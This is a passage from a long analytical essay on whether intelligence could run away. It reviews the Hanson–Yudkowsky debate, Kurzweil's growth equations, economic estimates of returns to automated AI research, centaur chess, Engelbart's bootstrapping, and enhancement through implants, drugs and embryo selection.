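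Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the dispute again in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of that exchange, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed in boxes so they could not learn from the design. He did not expect this to make Moore's law run ten times faster. That helps to explain why Sullivan's loop stayed so mild, since it depended on the engineers' brains, which had not changed. The history of computer-aided design is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the engineers thought faster too.

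### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil was the futurist best known for accelerating curves, but his basic equations produce no runaway. He set them out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. *V* is the power of computers for a given price, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

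*V* = *c*₁*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is ordinary exponential growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called this a "regular Moore's Law". Better computers add knowledge faster, and that knowledge makes computers better, but the doubling time stays constant because when computing power doubles, the knowledge added each year and the knowledge to be doubled both double too.

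In Yudkowsky's version, doubling the speed also doubles the percentage by which speed grows in a year, so the rate of growth is proportional to *W*² instead of *W*. Kurzweil notes in his appendix that if the rate is proportional to *W*², or to any power of *W* above 1, *W* reaches infinity at a definite date. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, whereas a rate proportional to *W* produces a steady doubling.

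Kurzweil called his assumption conservative, because in practice innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and his data showed slower growth. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He called this double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so growth becomes very fast but stays finite at every date.

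To explain the shrinking doubling time, he added that spending on computing grows exponentially. In that version of the model, growth accelerates only because spending rises at a rate set in advance. Elsewhere in the 2001 essay, he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times faster and more intelligent than today's, using their abilities to become faster and more intelligent still, until an hour brought a century of progress. That passage is closer to Yudkowsky's argument than to the essay's own equations.

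### The October 2000 thread

The Extropians returned to the subject of intelligence in the autumn of 2000. J. R. Molloy had remarked that as a brain gets smarter, it gets better at seeing how to improve itself. In *Intelligence increase*, Dan Fabulich (2000) asked him to suppose that each equal gain in intelligence takes exponentially more computation. A smarter brain would get through the next problem faster, but the problem's difficulty would have increased more than the brain's ability to solve it.

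For example, suppose a mind at level 1 does one unit of thinking a year, a mind at level 2 does two, and so on. Going from level 1 to level 2 takes two units of thinking, and each further level takes twice as many as the last. The first six steps then take 2, 2, 2.7, 4, 6.4 and 10.7 years. The mind keeps getting smarter, but each step after the second takes longer than the one before.

Fabulich thought the reverse was just as possible. Exponential gains in intelligence might take only a steadily growing number of steps, in which case intelligence would "go through the roof" as soon as people had the tools to alter their brains. Nobody knew which was right because those tools didn't exist. Molloy conceded the point and turned to how to protect geniuses from religious fanatics.

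The next day Hanson replied that there were data after all. People's IQ scores had risen through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Humanity's total thinking had also grown over that period, by about 1.5 per cent a year if measured by population or about 4 per cent if measured by world product. Hanson supposed that IQ grows as some power of this total. If computers came to do most of the thinking, and their power doubled every two years, IQ would double every 1.4 years by the first measure or every four years by the second. He called this a dramatic speedup, but far short of "super-minds overnight". If IQ was really rising in a straight line, as the graph suggested, the gains would be smaller still.

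Hanson seems to have made a slip in putting the growth of IQ at about 3 per cent a year. The usual estimate is about three points a decade, or 0.3 per cent a year for someone who scores 100. With that figure, his method gives a doubling time of ten or twenty-seven years. It is also unclear what doubling an IQ would mean, because the score ranks people against others of their age, and a score of 200 does not represent twice the intelligence of a score of 100.

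A deeper problem is that the Flynn effect may be weak evidence about minds that can rewrite themselves. Scores rose in the twentieth century because children had more schooling, better health and more practice at the kind of thinking that tests reward, not because anyone redesigned their brains. Peter McCluskey questioned on the list whether the effect was any guide to machines at all.

Molloy objected that human brains do not improve themselves in a feedback loop, whereas a machine could. Hanson answered that human IQ was rising, presumably not because of anything chimpanzees were doing, so there must be a feedback loop among humans. He asked, "What else could it possibly be?" But better food could raise test scores without the higher scores leading to better food. A feedback loop requires smarter people to cause the next rise, and the Flynn effect, as the rise in IQ scores is known, doesn't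 show that they do.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, accepted that humanity was such a loop but thought its growth would level off unless minds moved to a new physical basis. No amount of study, he said, would let him factor enormous numbers instantly in his head. He also thought that making the move without a break in the curve would take very clever timing. Hanson replied that technologies do this all the time. Particle accelerators and railway engines each went through several designs, and each design improved quickly and then levelled off in an S-shaped curve. The next design took over in time to keep the overall trend exponential, which Hanson thought was a natural result of economic forces. Leitl was "halfway convinced" and added that the news of the last few decades was enough to test the idea.

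Hanson complained that the rest of the list continued its long threads about exploding AIs, and that nobody thought his position plausible enough to argue against. He believed AIs might differ from people in many ways, but not much in how fast they learned. They could redesign their hardware and low-level code, but he expected few big gains after the easy ones. Samantha Atkins gave him some support, arguing that if an AI's knowledge was spread across a huge network of connections, extracting one subject might be as hard as extracting it from a human brain. AIs would then not simply pass on what they had learned to each other. Kurzweil expected the opposite, because a computer can copy its trained patterns to any other in seconds. Both were partly right about today's neural networks. Anyone with the file can copy a whole model, but transferring its knowledge of a single subject to another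 model is much harder.

### The evidence from evolution

In *What is the Singularity?*, the Singularity Institute saw no sign that smarter brains had become harder and harder to evolve. If anything, the larger developments seemed to have come at shorter intervals. Human brains tripled in size over about five million years, and the prefrontal cortex grew sixfold. The Institute took human and chimpanzee DNA to be 98.4 per cent alike, and calculated that the genetic instructions behind the difference would take up at most twelve million bytes.

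This evidence is relevant because natural selection does not get better at designing as its products get smarter. If a designer of constant ability produces improvements at a steady or rising rate, the improvements are presumably not getting much harder to find. A designer that improved along with its products would then speed up.

But the pace of evolution also depends on how much an improvement helps an animal survive and reproduce. Once our ancestors had tools and language, a slightly better brain may have helped them more than before. Evolution could then have sped up even though each step was harder. Nobody has a scale for comparing the steps, and all of them lie below the human level, whereas the dispute is about the steps above it.

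By 2013 Yudkowsky had turned the dispute into a question about returns on investment, meaning how much a mind's ability to think grows when it puts thought into improving itself. People read the evidence from human evolution, Moore's law and chess programs in opposite ways. He proposed that each side write down a curve for these returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

### How much harder is each doubling?

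A very simple curve is enough to bring the arguments together. Start with researchers who need two years to double the speed of their own research, and let each doubling take *d* times as much work as the last. After *k* doublings, the next one takes 2*d*ᵏ years of work at the original pace, but the researchers now get through 2ᵏ such years in each calendar year. The total time for all the doublings is

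2 × [1 + (*d*/2) + (*d*/2)² + (*d*/2)³ + …] years.

This sum is finite only if *d* is below 2, and then it equals 4/(2 − *d*).

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in years | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same (*d* = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years |
| Half as much again (*d* = 1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 8 years |
| Twice as much (*d* = 2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Unlimited |

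In Yudkowsky's series, *d* is 1. In Kurzweil's basic equation, *d* is exactly 2, because a doubled stock of knowledge takes twice as much computing to double again. When *d* is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the numbers based on Fabulich's worry, *d* keeps rising. A mind needs 2 units of thinking to go from level 1 to level 2, 12 to go from 2 to 4, and 240 to go from 4 to 8.

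To rule out a runaway, a sceptic therefore has to show that the work needed for each doubling grows at least as fast as the researchers' ability to do it, not just that improvements get harder. When *d* is 1.5, the eleventh doubling takes 58 times as much work as the first, and the runaway still happens.

The formula applies to smarter researchers as well as faster ones if one can express the gain as time saved, as METR did when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. This measure avoids Hanson's complaint about measuring quality, but only for work that the weaker mind could also finish.

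The figures Hanson asked for in 1998 now exist. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) cites an economic study that found the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research. Thorstad presents this as evidence against a runaway. But at one doubling every two years, those 43 years contain about 21 doublings, so each took only about 14 per cent more work than the last. With *d* at 1.14, Yudkowsky's figure of four years rises to four years and eight months.

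So Hanson was right that chips had become harder to improve, but the increase in difficulty was far too small to stop the series. However, this result treats additional researchers as equivalent to faster ones and leaves out the factories. It also assumes that *d* stays the same, although chip designers now work with parts only a few atoms across.

### Ten per cent smarter and twice as fast

Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he also shows how well they would work together. In his example, a machine more intelligent than any human takes two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and each successor does the same, indefinitely. Within four years of outside time, there would be infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would exceed any limit. He adds that the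 laws of physics would stop the process somewhere, though probably far above the human level.

Speed accounts for most of the runaway in this example. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent but no faster, intelligence would double about every fourteen and a half years, which is impressive but ordinary exponential growth. By the time the combined process had made the machines a million times faster, they would be only 6.7 times as intelligent as at the start, if such a ratio means anything. The rest of the rise to infinite intelligence would take place in the next two minutes.

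Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion rests mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers replies that small differences between designers can have large effects. Turing, for example, was not very different from an average person, yet he helped to create the computer. If returns do diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

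He also identifies a difficulty for uploads. A method of making minds leads to better minds only if somebody can extend it, which is not possible with every method. People make human-level minds by having children, but better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more accurate copy of a brain is still a copy of that brain. Fast uploads could therefore help start a runaway in intelligence only by finding another method, perhaps altering the copies.

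Thorstad finds the example of Turing unconvincing because it comes from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Nobody denies that returns can be high at the start, but the hypothesis requires them to stay high while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude. The example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

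Thorstad makes a strong point when he asks why fast growth should last. Like Yudkowsky, he uses the example of world population. In a 1960 model, it reached infinity in 2026, but late in 2026 it is a little over eight billion. A formula with a fixed *d* has the same weakness as that model, because it extends a relationship that held over one range to an untested range. Thorstad expects growth to be limited by resources and by any part of the process that nobody can speed up.

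Thorstad's argument about computing power applies less widely. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly steady gains in chess, protein folding and weather forecasting. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to improve faster than exponentially. This is a serious objection to an intelligence explosion that relies on adding computing power. A speed explosion does not depend on computing power in the same way, because a researcher who runs twice as fast does twice as much research in a year even if she is no more intelligent.

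### Estimates from AI research

Since AI systems began to do AI research, economists have tried to measure the threshold directly. Most of this work concerns software, which companies can improve without building anything physical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It measures the same thing as *d*, since *r* = 1/log₂ *d*, and *r* above 1 means *d* below 2.

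Chan and colleagues report an analysis by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, which corresponds to a *d* between about 1.8 and 1.4. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in this range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

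Limited computing power and long training times could hinder a runaway. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and faster thinking does not supply more chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu ask how far thinking can replace computing in AI research. A fixed supply of chips need not stop a runaway if a clever enough researcher can learn from a few small experiments, but it may if each new generation of AI requires larger ones. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that a runaway through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for some models.

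Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the kinds of gain that the futurists argued about. Efficiency is the amount of research an AI does with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Gains in efficiency are like having faster workers, or more of them, while gains in capability are like having better ones. Earlier models lumped the two together, which implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

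In Tadepalli's model, a runaway needs gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the AI does its own tasks ever faster but still has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less. Each kind of gain has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability, based on the growth in METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both uncertainty ranges extend well below 1. A runaway occurred in 49 per cent of the simulations, including none of those with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains and 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, so these figures concern only whether AI can replace human thinking in research.

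Yudkowsky considered intelligence more important than speed. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that intelligence is improving quickly enough for a runaway, and that low efficiency, meaning too little thinking per chip, is more likely to prevent one. Efficiency was the weaker of the two factors in 80 per cent of the simulations, but published estimates of efficiency gains differ by a factor of ten, so this ranking could change.

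AI companies report that the loop has started. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025, and that AI did 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI and Google say AI is part of almost all their technical work. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least several million such researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. This weakens Hanson's claim in the 2000 thread that a single laboratory would have too small a share of the world's computing to break through alone.

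However, the share of code or work that AI does is not the same as how much it speeds up research. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, and AI instantly does 80 per cent of the coding, her research goes about 1.7 times faster. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for a runaway but are probably getting close. To estimate *r* properly, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report these figures.

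## Could technology make people more intelligent?

Vinge thought a runaway could also begin with intelligence amplification (IA), the use of technology to make people more intelligent. He considered IA easier than AI because engineers could build on what the brain already does, whereas an AI project would have to figure out what we really are and then make a machine that is all of that. He also cited a precedent he called conjectural, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an accessory to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. A new kind of mind might likewise begin as an accessory to ours.

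Most of the projects Vinge proposed needed only computers and better ways of using them. One was to add displays to programs that search for the best solution to a problem by making small changes and keeping those that help, so that a person's intuition could steer the search. He thought decision-support programs behaved too much like oracles, and that users should be able to guide them in return. Software for meetings might treat the group as a single organism and separate each member's expertise from his ego. Vinge also wanted people to have network access away from their desks, and billions of people now carry devices that provide it. By his standard, each of them has gained something over natural intelligence, though people don't call them superhuman.

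Other projects involved the brain itself. A link to the brain that carried only 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking items from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. Adding new pathways to the brain would be much harder, which is why Vinge suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes.

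Of Vinge's proposed projects, letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments had the clearest result, because in chess one can measure how much each partner adds.

### A partner at the chessboard

Garry Kasparov organized the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue. He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each had a PC running a chess program beside the board. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. In a 2010 essay, Kasparov explained that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Both players could concentrate on strategy because the programs caught their blunders. The computers raised the standard of play, but they helped Topalov more because he was weaker at calculation.

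In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, in which people could enter with any help they liked. Teams of humans and computers beat even the strongest computers playing alone, including Hydra, a machine built for chess. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary PCs and four commercial chess programs, and in the final they beat a team that included a grandmaster. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. Without a computer, a player rated that far below an opponent should score about one point for every 316 the opponent scores. The result was so surprising that people suspected Kasparov of helping them, which he denied.

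Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into the right positions. The grandmasters understood chess better, but the amateurs were better at deciding what the machines should examine and which machine's analysis to trust. This is selection in Ashby's sense, because the people made a small choice and the programs made a much larger one.

The computer-chess expert Kenneth Regan later used a newer program to judge the moves of such teams. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by computers alone in the same years. The teams had 85 of the 100 best results when he counted how often a player chose the newer program's preferred move. When he measured the average size of errors instead, the teams at their best did slightly worse than the computers. The best computer results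 came from matches with more time per game, which may partly explain the teams' weaker showing.

In freestyle chess, human partners stopped being useful in the fastest games first. In November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) whether freestyle chess was reaching a turning point. Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013) quotes his reasons. In games of thirty or sixty seconds, people had added nothing for some time. At ninety minutes a game, the best human-computer teams had still beaten computers around 2008, but perhaps no longer did. With a day for each move, people still helped. People think far more slowly than the program, so their better judgment helps only if they have enough time to use it.

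Humans therefore remained useful longest in correspondence chess. In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2010) wrote that the amount a human could contribute "keeps shrinking". But in February 2016 he cited an interview with a correspondence player as evidence that humans still had something to add at that pace. In the discussion *do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player explained that people look for mistakes in published opening theory, steer their opponents into them, and compare several programs whose weaknesses they know.

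Even that advantage seems to have gone, leaving the team no stronger than the program alone. The correspondence world championship that began in 2022 produced 126 draws and no wins. This doesn't quite prove that the humans contributed nothing, because if programs now play almost perfectly, even a helpful partner would have nothing left to improve.

Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is *Over* Skynet Goes Live* (December 2017) described AlphaZero as the end of the human-computer chess team, which players called a centaur. AlphaZero had taught itself chess, so it didn't need human experts to tell it how to judge a position. According to The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025), programs are now so far ahead that one beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 at blitz despite starting each game without one of its knights.

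The chess teams support Vinge's claim that IA is easier, but only for a while. In 2005, adding a person to a weaker chess computer was an easier way to beat the best one than building a better computer. About ten years later, the programs had improved enough that the person was unnecessary at ordinary speeds.

### Why Engelbart's team did not take off

Unlike the chess players, Engelbart's team used their computers to build better ones. Engelbart called this bootstrapping, which Communications of the ACM describes as continually improving the improvement process. On 9 December 1968 he showed an audience in San Francisco working versions of the mouse, hypertext, email and videoconferencing. If people whose intelligence is amplified by technology can start a runaway increase in intelligence, one might have expected it to begin with this team.

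Hanson raised Engelbart's case in November 2008, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool that would use its tools to improve its tools and keep the results to itself until it could dominate most industries. Engelbart never planned anything like that, but Hanson thought nobody had come closer. Engelbart understood years before almost anyone else what computers could do for people who build computer tools, and he led a skilled team for many years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools they built do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving those tools.

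Hanson doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen modern software. Good tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anybody should expect a small team of AIs to do what Engelbart's team could not.

Yudkowsky replied on Overcoming Bias that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the most important part of the work. Word processors make it easier to cut and paste, but they don't help a writer think of a good argument, and most of the effort goes into that unseen thinking. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort went into struggling with the typewriter, then a tool he expected to raise writers' productivity by 20 per cent would raise it by only 2 per cent.

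In a comment on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic*, Hanson asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950. Yudkowsky answered that even a 50 per cent gain would not matter much unless it led to further gains. If a 50 per cent gain leads to one of 10 per cent and then one of 1 per cent, the total gain is about 67 per cent and the process is practically over. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1 per cent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half a per cent.

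One reader objected that Engelbart's idea had succeeded, because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, a loop Sullivan had pointed to in 1998. That is true of civilization as a whole, but the loop doesn't help a small team pull ahead of everyone else.

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's explanations of why Engelbart's team failed have different implications for AI. If the team failed because it was small, a small team of AIs should fail too, but if it failed because its tools could not do the hidden thinking, an AI that can do that thinking might succeed. We can't tell from Engelbart's case which explanation is right, because his team was small and its tools also could not think. Today's language models do some of the hidden thinking when they propose arguments and write programs. But a tool that does more of the thinking leaves less for the person to do, as happened in chess.

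### Algernon's Law

Yudkowsky thought no software could turn an average user into an Engelbart, and that doing so would probably require rewiring the brain directly. He had been interested in rewiring the brain since he was a teenager, and had also found a general reason to expect it to be hard. In a December 1996 email, he stated as a law that any major enhancement of human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. He called this Algernon's Law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after an operation and then declines and dies.

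Yudkowsky (1996) gave a more careful version of the argument on his web page *Algernon's Law*, limiting it to "simple" enhancements. He reasoned that our brains grew enormously in recent evolutionary time, and that the major mutations available must already have occurred. If a simple mutation could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, natural selection would have spread it to everyone. Since we don't all have such a mutation, he concluded that any such change must have side effects that outweighed its benefits to our ancestors.

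Yudkowsky proposed enhancing intelligence by creating "Specialists", whose brains would be stimulated in childhood so that one ability took neurons from others. A Specialist might be worse than other people at most things but solve problems that no one else could. He also pointed out that designers could combine several changes, each harmful by itself, that evolution would take ages to assemble. His plan, which nobody carried out, called for a year of tests on chimpanzees before anyone put wires into children's brains, and for the children's own informed consent.

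Algernon's Law made some people doubt smart drugs. In May 1997 the Extropians discussed Sandberg's view that a drug with only good effects on thinking was very unlikely, and one member said the law ruled out such a drug. *Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997) quotes a message from Michael Bowling, who objected that the law is about genes. It implies that an enhanced person may have fewer descendants, but it does not limit how intelligent she can become.

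Finney (2002) doubted that evolution had had time to find every simple improvement. He assumed that about a million years, or 50,000 generations, had passed since our ancestors became much more intelligent than apes. Bacteria that reproduce every hour go through that many generations in about six years. If he was right, some easy changes may remain untried. Selection may also have been too weak to spread small improvements that did occur.

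### When nature leaves room

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the law into a question that an inventor can ask about a particular enhancement: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved to be that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and list three kinds of good answer.

A larger brain may have fewer disadvantages today than it did in the past. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborns it uses 60 per cent. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could be fatal, but many people today would like to burn more calories. The birth canal also limited the size of babies' heads, but caesarean sections can now avoid that limit. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore see promise in treatments that would make the brain grow slightly more before birth or for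 slightly longer afterwards, though they describe these as hypothetical. They cite a correlation of 0.33 between brain size and mental ability. Even if the correlation were entirely causal, a brain larger by one standard deviation would add only about five IQ points.

Another possible answer is that people want something different from what natural selection favours. Selection favours people who leave many surviving relatives, while a mathematician may prefer to prove theorems. The remaining answer is that engineers have tools that weren't available to evolution. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution here, because evolution has often used primitive means to produce results that people still can't match with advanced technology.

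The challenge helps identify possible problems with an enhancement, though it doesn't settle whether the enhancement works. For example, a drug that keeps people awake may interfere with functions of sleep that nobody understands well, even though it might seem to pass because another function, saving energy, matters less now that food is plentiful.

### Implants, drugs and embryos

Brain-computer interfaces have so far mostly restored abilities that people had lost. In 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. In 2024, the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink learned to control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Neuralink said in September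 2025 that twelve people with severe paralysis had its implants. The technology greatly improves communication for these patients, but a healthy person who types and talks would lose speed by switching to it.

Faster links might not help healthy people much either. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, although their senses take in about a billion. If so, Vinge's optic-nerve link would deliver a hundred thousand times more than its user could process. It would improve access to information, but eyes already supply more than anyone can use. Implants that act on memory come closer to enhancing the mind itself. In 2018 a team led by Robert Hampson recorded patterns from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, and played them back as electrical pulses. Scores on memory tests rose by about 35 per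 cent. The participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. Many people with epilepsy have memory problems, so healthy people might gain less.

Drugs have small effects on mental performance. A 2020 analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to the 58th percentile. It helped most with recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, which treats sleepiness, improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations, and amphetamine had no reliable effect. In the experiment described earlier, nicotine increased speed but did not significantly raise test scores.

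Stimulants may even make reasoning worse. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people puzzles in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. On stimulants, people spent more time and tried more moves than on a placebo, but chose their moves less well. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on methylphenidate, one of the stimulants.

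Embryo selection is the only one of these routes aimed at general intelligence. When a couple has several embryos from in vitro fertilization, a laboratory can score each one by adding up the effects of thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny statistical link to test scores. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. This is a way around Algernon's Law, because no variant is a major enhancement alone, and natural selection may have been too weak to spread them all.

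The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is roughly

gain = *m* × *r* × 15/√2 IQ points,

where *r* is the correlation between the genetic score and IQ, and *m* is how far the best of the embryos should stand above their average, in standard deviations. The √2 is there because siblings differ less in their genes than unrelated people do. If the score accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in IQ, *r* is 0.22. With five embryos, *m* is 1.16 and the gain is 2.8 points. With ten, it is 3.6 points, and with a hundred, still only about six. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues, using the genetic scores available then, put the gain at about 2.5 points.

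Companies now sell genetic tests that predict the IQ of embryos. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was offering to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and promising a gain of more than six IQ points. Nucleus Genomics began offering parents IQ predictions for their embryos in 2025. The children are too young for anyone to have checked whether they score higher. If they do, it will be hard to say what improved, because a genetic score predicts the test result without showing whether a child thinks faster, remembers more or reasons better.

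### Brains or machines first?

Embryo selection also illustrates Yudkowsky's main complaint about enhancement, that it takes too long. A child from an embryo chosen in 2026 will turn 25 in about 2052. In September 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that surgical methods would need years of lead time and would have to start in infancy to be really effective. He also described enhancement as a two-stage cycle in which smarter people improve the technology and the technology then makes people smarter. An AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. He thought enhancement made for better stories because the characters have time to react.

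A commenter on *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* thought a cycle of this kind could still raise intelligence a great deal. If the average IQ rose by two standard deviations, many very intelligent people could work on raising it further. If the spread of scores stayed the same, about 118 times as many people would score above 145 as do now. But if each round has to begin in infancy, four rounds would take about a century.

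In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort. He put both AI and headbands linking the brain to a computer at 2020. Adults whose brains had been altered to make them more rational might come in 2015, and people altered as children might be contributing by 2030. By these estimates, enhancement was not clearly slower than AI. He preferred AI because money and programmers could speed it up enough for it to arrive before nanotechnology.

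Nanotechnological weapons did not arrive, so his reason for hurrying was mistaken. But he was right that AI would advance faster than human enhancement. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while the measured gains from drugs and embryo selection are a few IQ points at most. He was wrong about how AI would be built. The plan says that a mind would take a tremendous amount of brilliant programming, not just "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". The successful systems are much closer to what he rejected, since developers train large networks by fairly general methods on enormous quantities of human writing. Vinge's argument therefore applied to AI as well, because developers could use what human brains had already worked out without first understanding how brains do it.

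Vinge preferred IA partly for safety reasons. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than a hundred hours. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. IA might not slow events down, but it could help researchers keep up with them and let many thoughtful people watch and advise.

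Vinge's friend Mike Gannis objected to intelligence amplification (IA), arguing that people carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" in their brains, while a machine designed from scratch might be much less destructive. Vinge accepted the danger and rejected only Gannis's conclusion that he would trust no one but himself to become a god first. Vinge wanted researchers to work on IA in public, since nobody could ban secret military projects, and he wanted as many people as possible to benefit from it.

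## Could a human mind be run faster?

Nobody knows how to make living nerve cells work a thousand times faster, so a sped-up human mind would have to run on something else. Electronics looked like the obvious choice because electronic components are so fast. A Wikipedia article (2015) gives the usual figures. A neuron can fire at most 200 to 1,000 times a second, while a 2013 microprocessor ran at 5.5 billion clock cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at about 150 metres a second and electronic signals about two million times faster, roughly twice the ratio Drexler used. According to the article, an electronic counterpart of the brain might in theory think thousands to millions of times faster than we do.

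These figures compare individual parts, however, and one tick of a processor's clock does far less than one firing of a neuron. A firing neuron sends a signal across roughly a thousand synapses, and a program that imitates it must calculate the effect at each one. Bostrom allowed ten instructions per synapse in the transhumanists' FAQ, so a single firing takes about 10,000 instructions. The brain's 100 billion neurons also work at the same time, whereas a single processor has to simulate them one after another. If the 5.5-gigahertz chip carried out one instruction per tick, and each neuron fired 100 times a second, the chip would need about 210 days to imitate one second of thought. A mind running on it would be about 18 million times slower than ours, even though the chip's clock is millions of times faster than a neuron.

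Drexler's argument from the speed of parts avoids this problem, because he imagined a machine organized like a brain, with its own hardware for each part. Engineers have tried this on a tiny scale. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for uploading, cite a programmable chip that imitated a motor neuron at four times the neuron's natural speed, about ten times faster than ordinary software. They add that connecting many such circuits would require new techniques.

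### How much computing does a brain need?

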